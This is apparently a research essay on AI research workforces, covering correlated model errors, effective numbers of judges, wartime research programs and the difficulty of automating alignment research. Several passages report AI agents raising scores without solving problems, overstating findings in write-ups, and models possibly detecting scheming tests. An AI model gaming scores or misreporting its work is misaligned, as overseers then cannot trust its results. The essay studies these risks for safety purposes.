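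Human organizations also make sudden gains when they buy equipment or reorganize. AI workforces could improve in smaller, more frequent steps if developers trained their models continually on new work.

### Planning around model changes

A laboratory that expects to replace its AI models every few months should be careful about what it builds around the current ones. Earlier Claude models needed a complicated set of aids to play *Pokémon*, but Anthropic reports that Fable 5 finished the game using only the images on the screen. The earlier aids were therefore of little use to the new model. The same could happen to long instructions written to compensate for a research model's habit of, say, forgetting to run a control experiment.

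It would help to record facts about the project separately from workarounds for a model's weaknesses. Facts, such as which dataset contains errors, remain true when the model changes, but workarounds may become useless or even harmful. Staff can test each workaround by running a fixed set of past tasks on the new model with and without it.

Timing also works differently for an AI workforce, because a faster model may arrive partway through a job. Suppose a job would take the current model ten weeks, and a new model that needs only five is due in four weeks. A laboratory that waits for the new model finishes in nine weeks, one week sooner than if it used the current model throughout. If it starts now and switches after four weeks, the new model does the remaining 60 percent in three weeks, for a total of seven. This works only if the new model can take over partly finished work, so good records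 save two weeks compared with waiting.

Training a lesson into the weights needs more caution than adding it to a file, because it can affect every instance on every project and a developer can't undo it by deleting a sentence. The developer can first run a few instances on the new weights, compare their work with the old version's, and keep the old weights in case the lesson is wrong.

That comparison should include the quality of the research as well as its cost. Calship's output per worker looks like impressive learning if one ignores the fractures in its ships. A laboratory that judges a new model by experiments per dollar could likewise overlook flaws in its results, particularly if they take months to appear.

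## Do a thousand copies count as a thousand researchers?

A thousand instances of one model can do the work of a thousand employees, but they all have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. How much this matters depends on what a laboratory wants them for. Shared errors do little harm if the aim is to get through more tasks, but they limit the range of ideas the instances can search and can make it useless for them to check one another's conclusions.

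### Doing more tasks

Suppose a thousand instances each clean a separate dataset every week, with a 10 percent chance of failing. On average they clean 900 correctly, whether or not they tend to fail together. The total will nearly always be between 870 and 930 if they fail independently, but it might be 990 one week and 600 the next if they tend to fail together.

Staff would therefore need to check a sample before relying on the results. Even so, a thousand instances do about a thousand times as much of this work as one.

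### Searching more ideas

A search needs only one success, so another attempt is worth making if it might succeed where the earlier ones failed. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of solving any given problem in one attempt. A hundred attempts at each problem would solve 63 percent of them, and a thousand would solve nearly all.

Now suppose the model has a 10 percent chance on one problem in ten and no chance on the others. Its average success rate is still 1 percent, but a thousand attempts at each problem would solve only a tenth of them, because the rest need an idea that this model never produces.

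Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, measured how varied AI systems' research ideas are. They ran five models in five kinds of research software and collected 219,655 ideas in 155 areas of science. They then used a program that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, and calculated the average distance between ideas in the same area. The average was 0.554 for AI ideas and 0.599 for human papers, so the AI ideas were 7.5 percent less spread out. Using several models helped only slightly, since ideas from different models were 0.570 apart on average. Mathematics was the only one of twelve fields where AI ideas weren't more concentrated than human papers.

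A gap of 7.5 percent is small for a workforce that can produce hundreds of thousands of ideas, and distance in meaning doesn't show whether an idea is good. But the AI ideas also stayed closer than later human work did to the papers the systems started from, even though every system had instructions to propose something novel.

A study of data analysis had a different result. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied using the same data. Each agent worked on it twenty separate times. Codex tried about as many statistical models per run as the human teams, and Claude Code tried about three times as many. By the study's measures, the agents' methods were at least as varied as the humans', and most of their estimates were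 similar to the humans'.

The tasks may explain the difference. An analyst can list the reasonable ways to measure immigration and try them all, but a researcher can't list ideas that no one has had yet. Copies may therefore do well at searching known options and less well at inventing new ones.

Someone also has to recognize a good result, and a majority vote among models can be a poor way to do it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered the same legal questions, and at least one was right 98.4 percent of the time. A majority vote picked the right answer only 84.3 percent of the time, less often than the best single model, which was right 90.5 percent of the time. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

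### The effective number of judges

People consult several judges in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. Suppose *n* judges estimate the same quantity, their errors average zero over many questions, and each judge's error has variance *σ*². If any two judges' errors have correlation *r*, the variance of the average error is

(*σ*²/*n*²) × [*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*] = *σ*² × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

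The first *n* in the square brackets comes from the judges' separate errors, and *n*(*n* − 1)*r* comes from the errors that pairs of judges share. With *m* independent judges, the variance would be *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number, which is how many independent judges would be as reliable as the group:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, takes this formula from a 1965 book on survey sampling by Leslie Kish. If the errors are independent, *r* is 0 and a thousand judges count as a thousand. If the judges always make identical errors, *r* is 1 and they count as one. In between, correlation reduces the number very quickly:

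- When *r* is 0.2, a thousand judges count as 1,000 / 200.8, or about 5.
- When *r* is 0.77, they count as 1,000 / 770.2, or about 1.3.

However many judges there are, the effective number can't exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.2, ten judges are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, and another 990 add only 1.4.

The formula assumes that the judges are equally accurate, that every pair is equally correlated, and that the result is a plain average of their estimates. It also assumes that the judges share no bias. If everyone overestimates by 10 percent, so does the average, even when the remaining errors are independent. The value of *r* applies only to the judges and questions for which it was measured. The effective number doesn't measure accuracy, because a few excellent judges with correlated errors can still be more accurate than many poor ones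 with independent errors.

Even a correct value of *r* doesn't determine how often a majority vote is wrong. Suppose three judges answer four questions and each gets two wrong. In the first case, all three miss the first question, and each misses one other question that the others get right. In the second, nobody misses the first question, and a different pair of judges misses each of the other three. The correlation between any two judges is zero in both cases, so the effective number of judges is three. But the majority vote gets one question wrong in the first case and three in the second.

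Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that correlations between pairs of models aren't enough to determine how often all the models fail at once. Chen tested 67 models on a set of mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 percent of the set. The estimate based on pairwise correlations was about 2 percent. The exact rate is uncertain because 17 is a small number, but no method of choosing among the 67 answers could have solved these problems.

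### How strongly AI errors are correlated

The largest survey, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers over 350 models. It measures how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. On Helm, a public leaderboard, the models agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed among the wrong options. On another, run by Hugging Face, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for guessing. These are rates of agreement, so they can't replace *r* in the formula.

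Models from the same company agreed more often on these two leaderboards, but so did accurate models from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that the more capable of 130 models made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for accurate models agreeing more often.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade other models' answers. The judges favored models whose mistakes resembled their own, even when the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, one large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model's answers as 71 percent correct and a more capable Llama model's as 67 percent correct. An AI reviewer may therefore approve an error because it would have made the same one.

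These studies compare different models, but Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) studied true copies in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They collected about 2.5 million answers from 15 open models, which estimated quantities that people can only guess at roughly. The errors of two copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so thirty copies counted as 1.1 independent judges. Averaging thirty answers reduced the typical model's error by 1.7 percent. If the copies' errors had been independent, with no shared bias on any question, the reduction would have been at least 74 percent.

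On any one question, the copies' answers varied independently around the same wrong value, so averaging more of them gave a more precise estimate of that value, not of the correct one. Three rounds of debate among the copies removed 93 percent of their disagreement but hardly changed their shared error. A laboratory that took their agreement as a sign of accuracy would have become more confident for no good reason.

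The models in that study were small, with at most 72 billion parameters. Stronger models from different companies are less alike than copies, but still far from independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right over 90 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as only 1.4 independent judges. For ten judges built from five small open models, the correlation between errors was only 0.21.

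On that test, the correlation among the frontier models hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for how hard the small models had found each question. This suggests that the correlation doesn't arise simply because the frontier models all fail the hardest questions.

The figure is even higher in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all old models now, forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The mean correlation between their errors was 0.77.

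Part of that correlation comes from Spiro's definition of an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no." Two forecasters who said 50 percent to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception, because their errors would be identical on every question. The 0.77 correlation therefore reflects both shared mistakes and events that were hard for anyone to predict.

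The table sets these measurements side by side, with Kohli's test of nine models from seven families:

| Study | Judges | Task | Mean *r* | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30 copies of one small model | Estimating quantities | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Spiro | 3 older models | Forecasting events | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 frontier models | Choosing the better answer | 0.56 | 1.4 |
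| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 judges built from 5 small models | Choosing the better answer | 0.21 | 3.5 |

The tasks differ, so the order of the rows is only a rough guide. The last row also isn't a recommendation, because on the 400 questions that both groups answered, a majority of the ten small judges was right 60 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for a majority of the three frontier models.

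When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent.

A thousand people wouldn't count as a thousand independent judges either. Spiro cites earlier research that found a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors. At those values, a thousand people count as between 3 and 10 independent judges, while a thousand copies, with a correlation of 0.91, count as 1.1. Kohli also found people to be more independent, with ten human judgements counting as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, but that estimate comes from random draws from pooled answers, not real panels. The human advantage in checking therefore seems to be severalfold, far less than the headcount would suggest.

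### Ten papers with one hidden assumption

Research often requires combining evidence from whole papers. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes ten papers by AI agents, each giving some evidence that the next model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, their combined evidence is strong. But they might all depend on the same theory of why AI agents behave as they do, without anyone noticing. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers could be worthless.

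Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose reviewers start out thinking the model is equally likely to be safe or scheming, and are 90 percent sure of the theory the papers share. A safe model would pass the test in every paper. A scheming model would pass each test half the time if the theory is right, and every time if the theory is wrong, because the tests then couldn't detect scheming.

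The model passes all ten tests. Reviewers who ignore the shared theory calculate that a scheming model had a (1/2)¹⁰ chance of doing so, or about 1 in 1,000, and conclude that the risk of scheming is about 0.1 percent. The correct chance is

0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101

which makes the risk 0.101 / (1 + 0.101), or about 9 percent. Almost all of that comes from the possibility that the theory is wrong, so ninety more papers of the same kind would lower the risk only from 9.2 to 9.1 percent. Reviewers who counted a hundred papers as independent would think scheming practically impossible.

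None of the papers has to contain a mistake for this to happen. Each one could state its own uncertainty correctly, and the safety assessment would still go wrong when someone combined them. Bowkis and colleagues give three reasons why uncertainties might be linked:

- The agents share weights and training data, and may have learned to satisfy the same flawed grading system.
- The human reviewers have biases in common.
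- The papers share methods, assumptions and concepts.

The first is unique to AI workforces. The other two also affect human research, though agents can produce many more papers for reviewers to combine. Links can also be hard to find, because a group of papers may depend on one another in a way that can't be seen by comparing any two of them, as with the three judges. Links can appear suddenly too. If a new model becomes able to manipulate its own training, every paper that set this possibility aside becomes unreliable at the same time.

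An agent could select a few key papers, which would leave fewer links to untangle, but the assessment would then depend on that agent's judgement. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest borrowing methods from safety engineering, such as a diagram of which conclusions depend on which assumptions. This helps with assumptions that people have noticed, but the dangerous ones are those nobody thought to write down. These are hardest to find in fuzzy tasks, where no clear test can show that an assumption is false.

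### Parallel work on the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project used its large workforce to try several ideas at once. Of the five methods under way in May 1942, three separated the useful isotope of uranium (by centrifuge, by diffusing a gas through fine barriers, and by deflecting atoms in a magnetic field), and two used reactors to make plutonium. The project's leaders soon dropped the centrifuge, and in 1944 they added thermal diffusion, which separated isotopes using differences in temperature. By 1945, the project had combined the formerly competing separation methods, with the two diffusion plants supplying partly enriched uranium to the magnetic one.

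Los Alamos also worked on two bomb designs. The gun design fired one piece of bomb material into another, and the implosion design used explosives to squeeze the material from all sides. The laboratory at first expected the gun to work for plutonium as well as uranium. In 1944, measurements showed that reactor-made plutonium released too many stray neutrons, which would have set off a plutonium gun too early and wasted most of its power. The laboratory abandoned the plutonium gun that July and moved many of its staff to implosion, which a small group had been studying since 1943.

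The parallel work helped because the designs could fail for different reasons. People at the same laboratory worked on both, so it didn't require two kinds of scientist. A thousand copies of one model could in principle work in parallel this way if a manager gave them different problems. A measurement settled whether the plutonium gun would work, so the laboratory didn't have to vote on it.

Both designs still relied on the same physics of chain reactions, so having two would not have helped if that physics had been wrong. Most nineteenth-century physicists did share a mistaken assumption. They believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the luminiferous aether, even though they lacked evidence for it. They worked in many countries and had different teachers, but they had learned the same theory of waves. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the aether in an 1887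 experiment, and physicists abandoned it only after Einstein published special relativity in 1905.

Human workforces can therefore share an assumption for decades. In physics, evidence that did not depend on the shared assumption eventually corrected the error, and physicists could wait for it without serious harm. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that an alignment error might come to light only after a dangerous model is in use.

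### What can reduce shared errors

The easiest remedy is to assign instances different directions. This can widen a search, but the effect may not last, since Anthropic's agents in the August study soon drifted back to one method. The bomb project's methods stayed separate because each had its own staff, plants and budget. An AI laboratory could similarly reserve computing time for each direction and assign one team to look for evidence against a theory that all the others rely on.

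Assigning directions to the copies helps much less with checking, because they still judge the results with the same weights. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests, making the models' answers more random changed a team's error by about 1 percent at most. Giving each copy its own instructions appeared to help a little, but the improvement was too small to rule out chance.

Instructions can also lead copies to make the same error, as a faulty briefing does with a team of researchers. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, its estimates stayed almost the same, but the share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10 to 90 percent.

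Another option is to mix models from different families. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online products, judges from the same family had a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for judges from different families. The 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones, but together they outperformed each individual judge. In Kohli's tests, though, family made little difference, and the three most strongly correlated pairs all came from different companies. Hossain and colleagues also found that frontier models from different companies were about as correlated as those from the same company.

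Mixing strong and weak models increases their independence. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six frontier ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The larger group was the most accurate they tested on safety questions, but the three best frontier models alone did better on general questions. Fortuna and Bertalanič likewise found that no mixture significantly beat a team of copies of the most accurate model.

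Replacing redundant LLM judges may work better than adding more. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two of them with models ranked fifteenth or lower. The panels' accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and their errors became more varied.

Company names are evidently a poor guide to which models err independently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better one by comparing the text that 38 models produced. If *C*(*x*) is the size of text *x* after compression, and *xy* is the two texts joined together, their measure starts from

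distance = [*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))] / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))

Suppose two texts each compress to 100 kilobytes. If they share many patterns, the joined file might compress to 120 kilobytes, for a distance of 0.2. If they share few, it might compress to 180, for a distance of 0.8. Tieman and Markou also compressed scrambled copies of the texts to remove the part of the distance that came only from using different characters.

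Pairs of models whose text differed more in order were less likely to give the same wrong answer across ten separate benchmarks. The rate of shared failure, corrected for chance, fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the most different. Differences in the meaning of the responses didn't reliably predict shared failure once the researchers controlled for ability.

This suggests that two models can produce different outputs and still fail on the same questions. But the relationship was weak, with a rank correlation of about −0.2, and the researchers haven't tested whether a team chosen this way makes fewer mistakes. A laboratory can measure correlations directly when it has questions with known answers, but many of the most important questions in alignment have no known answers. A mixture of models also wouldn't remove an error that all of them learned from the same literature.

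Human dissenters can question assumptions that every available model shares. But they aren't fully independent of the models, which learn from human writing. Spiro found that before ChatGPT, human forecasters leaned the wrong way on largely the same subjects as the models, though the comparison covered only five subjects and the resemblance disappeared in later data. People also share biases with their colleagues, so a laboratory would do better to pick reviewers from outside its own circle.

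One independent person can add a lot. By the same formula, a thousand copies with a correlation of 0.91 count as 1.1 independent judges. Adding a person who is as accurate as one copy and errs independently would raise that to 2.1, but only if that person's view gets nearly as much weight in the final decision as the copies' joint view. As one vote among 1,001, that person would change almost nothing. A laboratory that wants dissent to count should therefore let the dissenter delay a conclusion until someone has answered the objection.

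## Did past surges succeed because their results were cheap to check?

A laboratory needs dissenters less when an experiment can settle the argument, as a measurement did for the plutonium gun. This may be one reason the famous surges could absorb so many people so quickly. They mostly produced devices and drugs, which either worked or didn't, so a bad idea or a careless recruit could do only limited harm before somebody noticed. If that is why they succeeded, a surge of AI labor should do well on problems that have an easy, reliable test and much worse on the rest.

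### How a test makes uneven work usable

Suppose a share *p* of a laboratory's ideas are good, and a test passes a share *s* of the good ideas and a share *f* of the bad ones. The share of accepted ideas that are good is then

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose half of a small expert group's ideas are good. The laboratory then grows tenfold by hiring less able people, until only one idea in ten is good. It now has twice as many good ideas and 18 times as many bad ones. If a strict test passes 90 percent of the good ideas and 1 percent of the bad, the share of accepted ideas that are good falls from 99 to 91 percent. If a lenient reviewer passes just as many good ideas but 40 percent of the bad, the share falls from 69 to 20 percent.

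The test also has to use few resources, because the laboratory must run it on every idea. And the workers mustn't be able to cheat on it. A radar set that can't detect a plane will fail its trial however much its builders want it to pass. Anthropic's agents, by contrast, found several ways to raise a score without solving the problem, and every such trick increases *f*.

### Testing at OSRD

According to Gross and Sampat, OSRD put its radar laboratory at MIT partly because the ocean and Boston's airport were nearby for testing. They rank the proximity fuze among OSRD's most important contributions to the fighting. The fuze used radar to set off an artillery shell at a fixed distance from its target, so a crew could fire a batch of shells and count how many burst in the right place.

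These tests took some organizing. A field test could need anything from a single radar set to thousands of rockets, and an OSRD office had to find a manufacturer to build them. Military testers working without the scientists often misused a device, made up their own tests or drew the wrong conclusions, so OSRD began sending scientists along. *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) credits OSRD's close ties with the military for the rapid feedback it got. OSRD had to build those ties, and it never fully solved the problem of military liaison officers moving on to other posts.

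The search for malaria drugs relied most heavily on screening. OSRD supported work on more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in humans. If, for example, ten of the 14,000 would work in people, and the animal tests passed nine of those ten along with one in 200 of the rest, doctors would have 79 candidates and would find a working drug for about every nine they tried. Without the animal tests, they would have to try about 1,400 for each working drug. A chemist who contributed a hundred useless compounds would have wasted some materials and animals, but hardly any of the doctors' time.

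Some of OSRD's medical testing was easy to arrange because its contractors ran trials on prisoners and people living in institutions, in ways that today's rules forbid. Chloroquine, the best drug to come out of the malaria screen, arrived too late for the war. Soldiers instead took atabrine, an older German drug, after researchers established in 1943 that it was safe and effective and General MacArthur more or less ordered his troops to use it.

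An easy test didn't guarantee success. The synthetic penicillin program failed even though bacteriologists could readily test whether a substance killed bacteria. The bomb program succeeded although nobody could test a complete weapon until July 1945. Its scientists measured parts of the problem and used theory to connect them. In December 1942 they produced the first controlled chain reaction, in a reactor that would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for a bomb.

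OSRD had other advantages. James Conant, one of its leaders, thought basic research should be done before a crisis, and much of it was already done for radar, since physicists knew how to transmit, reflect and receive radio waves. OSRD had also engaged most of the country's top physicists, so its labor may have been much less uneven than the hypothesis assumes.

### The War on Cancer

The American campaign against cancer began with similar confidence. President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971, and the budget of the National Cancer Institute roughly tripled over the next five years. In 1997, John Bailar and Heather Gornik reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the country's age-adjusted cancer death rate was 6 percent higher in 1994 than in 1970. The rate had already peaked in 1991, and has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke.

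The contrast between radar and cancer research seems at first to fit the hypothesis well. A radar engineer could learn in an afternoon whether a change had helped, while a trial of a cancer treatment may have to follow patients for years to learn whether it extends their lives. Preventive measures can take decades to show an effect.

But cancer researchers had an easy test too. From the 1950s, the National Cancer Institute tested large numbers of compounds on mice with leukemia. A drug that cured leukemia in mice could still do little for people with lung or colon cancer. Around 1990 the institute switched to a panel of 60 human tumor cell lines from several kinds of cancer.

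Progress was much faster against childhood leukemia, which once killed most patients and is now usually cured. Doctors could examine a patient's blood and bone marrow and learn within weeks whether a drug was clearing the cancer cells, so they could try many combinations and doses and use each trial to plan the next.

This comparison within a single program is more informative than comparing cancer with radar, but it doesn't isolate the effect of testing either. Leukemia may be easier to treat with drugs than most solid tumors. Cancer is also many diseases, and in 1971 biologists understood little about how any of them start. Researchers didn't show until 1976 that a cancer-causing gene carried by a virus had come from a normal animal gene. The cancer program tried to solve a problem before the basic science was ready, which OSRD mostly avoided.

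The two programs also faced different standards. OSRD succeeded if it gave the military something better than what it already had, while critics judged the cancer program by national death rates, which depend on smoking and medical care as well as on research. By 1976 the cancer program had run for as long as OSRD did, but most of the results of its research came later.

Gross and Sampat ask in their 2021 paper whether there are failed crisis programs to learn from. Without a good collection of such failures, nobody can say how much of the difference between surges comes from cheap testing. The cases do support the narrower claim that cheap tests let a program use more people and try more ideas, if the tests predict the result people care about and somebody has an idea worth testing.

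### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can now have a computer check a proof, which is a stricter test than any OSRD had. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The classification is a complete list of the finite simple groups, the basic pieces from which all finite groups are built. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof runs to about 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

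Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which in 24 days translated the proof of the classification of finite simple groups into about 43.1 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Someone who read a line every second, eight hours a day, would need about four years to read them all. Nobody has to, because a program called Lean's kernel checks every logical step, as Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

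In the formula, *f* is close to zero and each test takes very few resources. Agents can therefore produce any number of bad arguments without putting the theorem at risk. It also matters much less that copies make the same mistakes, since the kernel doesn't share them.

People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one they meant to prove, because Lean would also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. But checking the statement and the definitions it uses is a small task compared with checking the proof.

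Before this, mathematicons had to rely partly on one another's word. *Big mathematics* (Remmert and Waldecker) treats trust and consensus as part of the history of the classification. The agents' work exposed 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, as well as many typographical and similar minor errors. The most serious departure concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. The published proof was wrong, but the theorem is true (Cook, 2026, *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*), and Axiom's team proved it another way.

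Axiom was translating an existing proof, but the same kind of check works for new results. It reports that the project also produced a new result in group theory.

Suppose a thousand agents each spend 100 hours looking for a proof of an open problem, and only one succeeds. The other 99,900 hours may be worthless, but that doesn't make the proof any less reliable.

The wartime lesson therefore applies very well to mathematics. Easy testing lets a program tolerate work of uneven quality for reasons that depend on the problem, and it makes little difference whether people or AI instances do the work.

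### Research questions without an answer key

Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions that have no such check. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, so that the agents couldn't look up the answers, and asked researchers who wrote those papers to grade the agents' work as they would a conference submission. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyzes tables is receiving data unlike the data it was built for.

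Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and credits for processors. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The graders gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One grader, Viet Nguyen, objected that the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after trying a few signals from inside the model and seeing them fail.

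The agents proposed hypotheses much like the ones the human authors had started with, then dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budgets unspent.

The agents went through about fifteen rounds of review by an AI that saw only the finished paper. The reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human graders. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to rethink the research.

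Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. The result therefore doesn't establish that AI reviewers can already recognize bad research, or that agents only need to learn to use their advice.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had their own answers in mind and knew that an AI had written the papers. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in much the same ways. The agents didn't hide or misrepresent their results.

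Human judgement of such papers is unreliable. The organizers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees review the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and roughly half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. A laboratory that used conference acceptance as its test would have a much larger *f* than Axiom.

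*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a case that fits the hypothesis less well. The research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen that method, but they could measure their progress by checking whether their own methods improved a model's performance. Even so, after experiments costing thousands of dollars, recent frontier models achieved at most 15 percent of the human method's gain.

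Like the penicillin chemists, these agents had a good test but lacked a good enough idea to test. Their write-ups also overstated their findings, which Epoch could tell because it had the measurements. If the question had been more like those in Kirgis and colleagues' study, a reader would have had to study the paper to discover the exaggeration.

Such results may go out of date quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026) find that the abilities models need for AI research are also getting harder to measure. But in November 2026, Hong (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

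### Where alignment research falls

Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people can judge it:

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Number-go-up | They see whether a measured quantity improved | Making a model less sycophantic on a benchmark |
| Normal science | They compare ideas with experiments, or check the mathematics | Finding out whether penalizing a model for stating bad intentions stops the bad behavior or only hides it |
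| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it | Working out which dangers a safety plan has to cover |

Both of Anthropic's studies were "number-go-up" research, in which progress means improving a measurable score. Carlsmith is also fairly optimistic about normal science, because physicists and biologists have a long record of agreeing on which results hold up. Alignment researchers have some advantages over biologists, since they can inspect every part of a model and run experiments at the speed of a computer.

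Carlsmith worries most about conceptual research, which is work that lacks a good check, however deep or shallow its ideas are. People have argued about philosophy and politics for centuries without reaching the agreement common in physics. Einstein's theory of relativity took a great conceptual leap, but it belongs with normal science because astronomers could test its predictions. A question can move from one category to the other. Researchers once had only arguments about whether AI systems would deceive the people training them, and now they can run experiments on it.

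Jan Leike draws a related distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has a clear test of success, and experts agree on the result. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper implies, lacks such a test, and reasonable experts may disagree.

Bowkis and colleagues add that fuzzy tasks are dangerous only when people make systematic errors in judging them. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a photograph show a bus, but almost anyone can tell whether it does, so people can train an AI system to recognize buses by correcting its answers. When human judgement is systematically wrong, an AI system that learns from it will learn to make the mistakes people approve of.

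They expect this to make errors in AI research harder to find than errors in human research. Training rewards agents for work that looks right to reviewers, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a test of whether a model is scheming "scheming_test.py," and the model would know from the filename that it is being tested.

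Even work that looks easy to check can depend on judgment calls that are hard to check. An agent that searches for bad behavior in a model has to choose which behavior to look for, what situations to put the model in and how to interpret its responses. A program can count how often the model misbehaved in those situations, but it can't show whether they were the right ones to test.

### Tests that are too dangerous to run

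Some alignment questions do have a clear answer that people could observe. A company could find out whether a very capable AI would turn against people by giving the AI a chance to do so. Charlie Griffin of the UK AI Security Institute calls such tasks "unsafe to verify." *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes a trade-off between how direct a test is and how safe it is. For example, testing a drug in a dish is safer than giving it to patients, whom it may kill, but may not show what the drug does in people.

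Work on making AI more capable usually has tests that are fairly direct and fairly safe. Griffin's example is training an AI to make money. A developer can start with pretend trades, move on to real ones, and then let the AI help run a company. A failure does more damage at each step, but the developer usually survives to try again. Alignment researchers can run plenty of safe tests on weaker models, but the most direct test of a superintelligence could cause a catastrophe.

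The Manhattan Project faced one such question when some of its physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might start a runaway reaction in the atmosphere. They couldn't test this safely, but they calculated that the air would lose energy faster than the reaction could supply it. A reader commenting on Griffin's note observes that Army officers had to take the physicists' word for this.

The size of the workforce helped little here. A few experts answered the question using physics that others had tested in many safer experiments. Alignment researchers don't yet have a theory of AI behavior that is nearly as well tested, so they can't make a comparable calculation about a system far more capable than the ones they have studied.

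### Whether solving scorable problems helps with the rest

Many alignment problems have usable tests. Anthropic's August study alone covered ten faults that existing benchmarks can measure, and researchers can build more benchmarks. The optimistic reply is that solving these problems will help people with the ones that lack usable tests.

For the second half, Carlsmith argues that people could use automated researchers to run huge numbers of experiments on how to judge research. For instance, they could leave recent string theory results out of an AI's training data. Physicists who don't know string theory would then try to get the AI to produce those results, by having AI systems debate one another or by breaking the problem into smaller parts. Specialists already know the results, so they could check which method worked. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments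 and measure whether AI assistance helps people find them.

Researchers could also study how AI systems behave as problems get harder. Suppose people can judge solutions to problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3. They could train an AI on level 1 problems and see whether it does honest, competent work at level 2. If it does, they have some reason to expect the same at level 3.

Bowkis and colleagues are less hopeful about this kind of extrapolation. Suppose a developer trains agents to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping the agents will learn to design better tests. If the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agents may learn only to predict their results. To measure how well the skill had carried over, the developer would already need to be able to judge the harder task of designing tests.

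Yet they recommend much the same experiments as Carlsmith does, including tasks that experts can judge and other people can't. Both sides can learn from the same results. Success on these tasks would show that a method can help people catch mistakes an expert would have caught, but it would be weaker evidence about mistakes that every expert makes.

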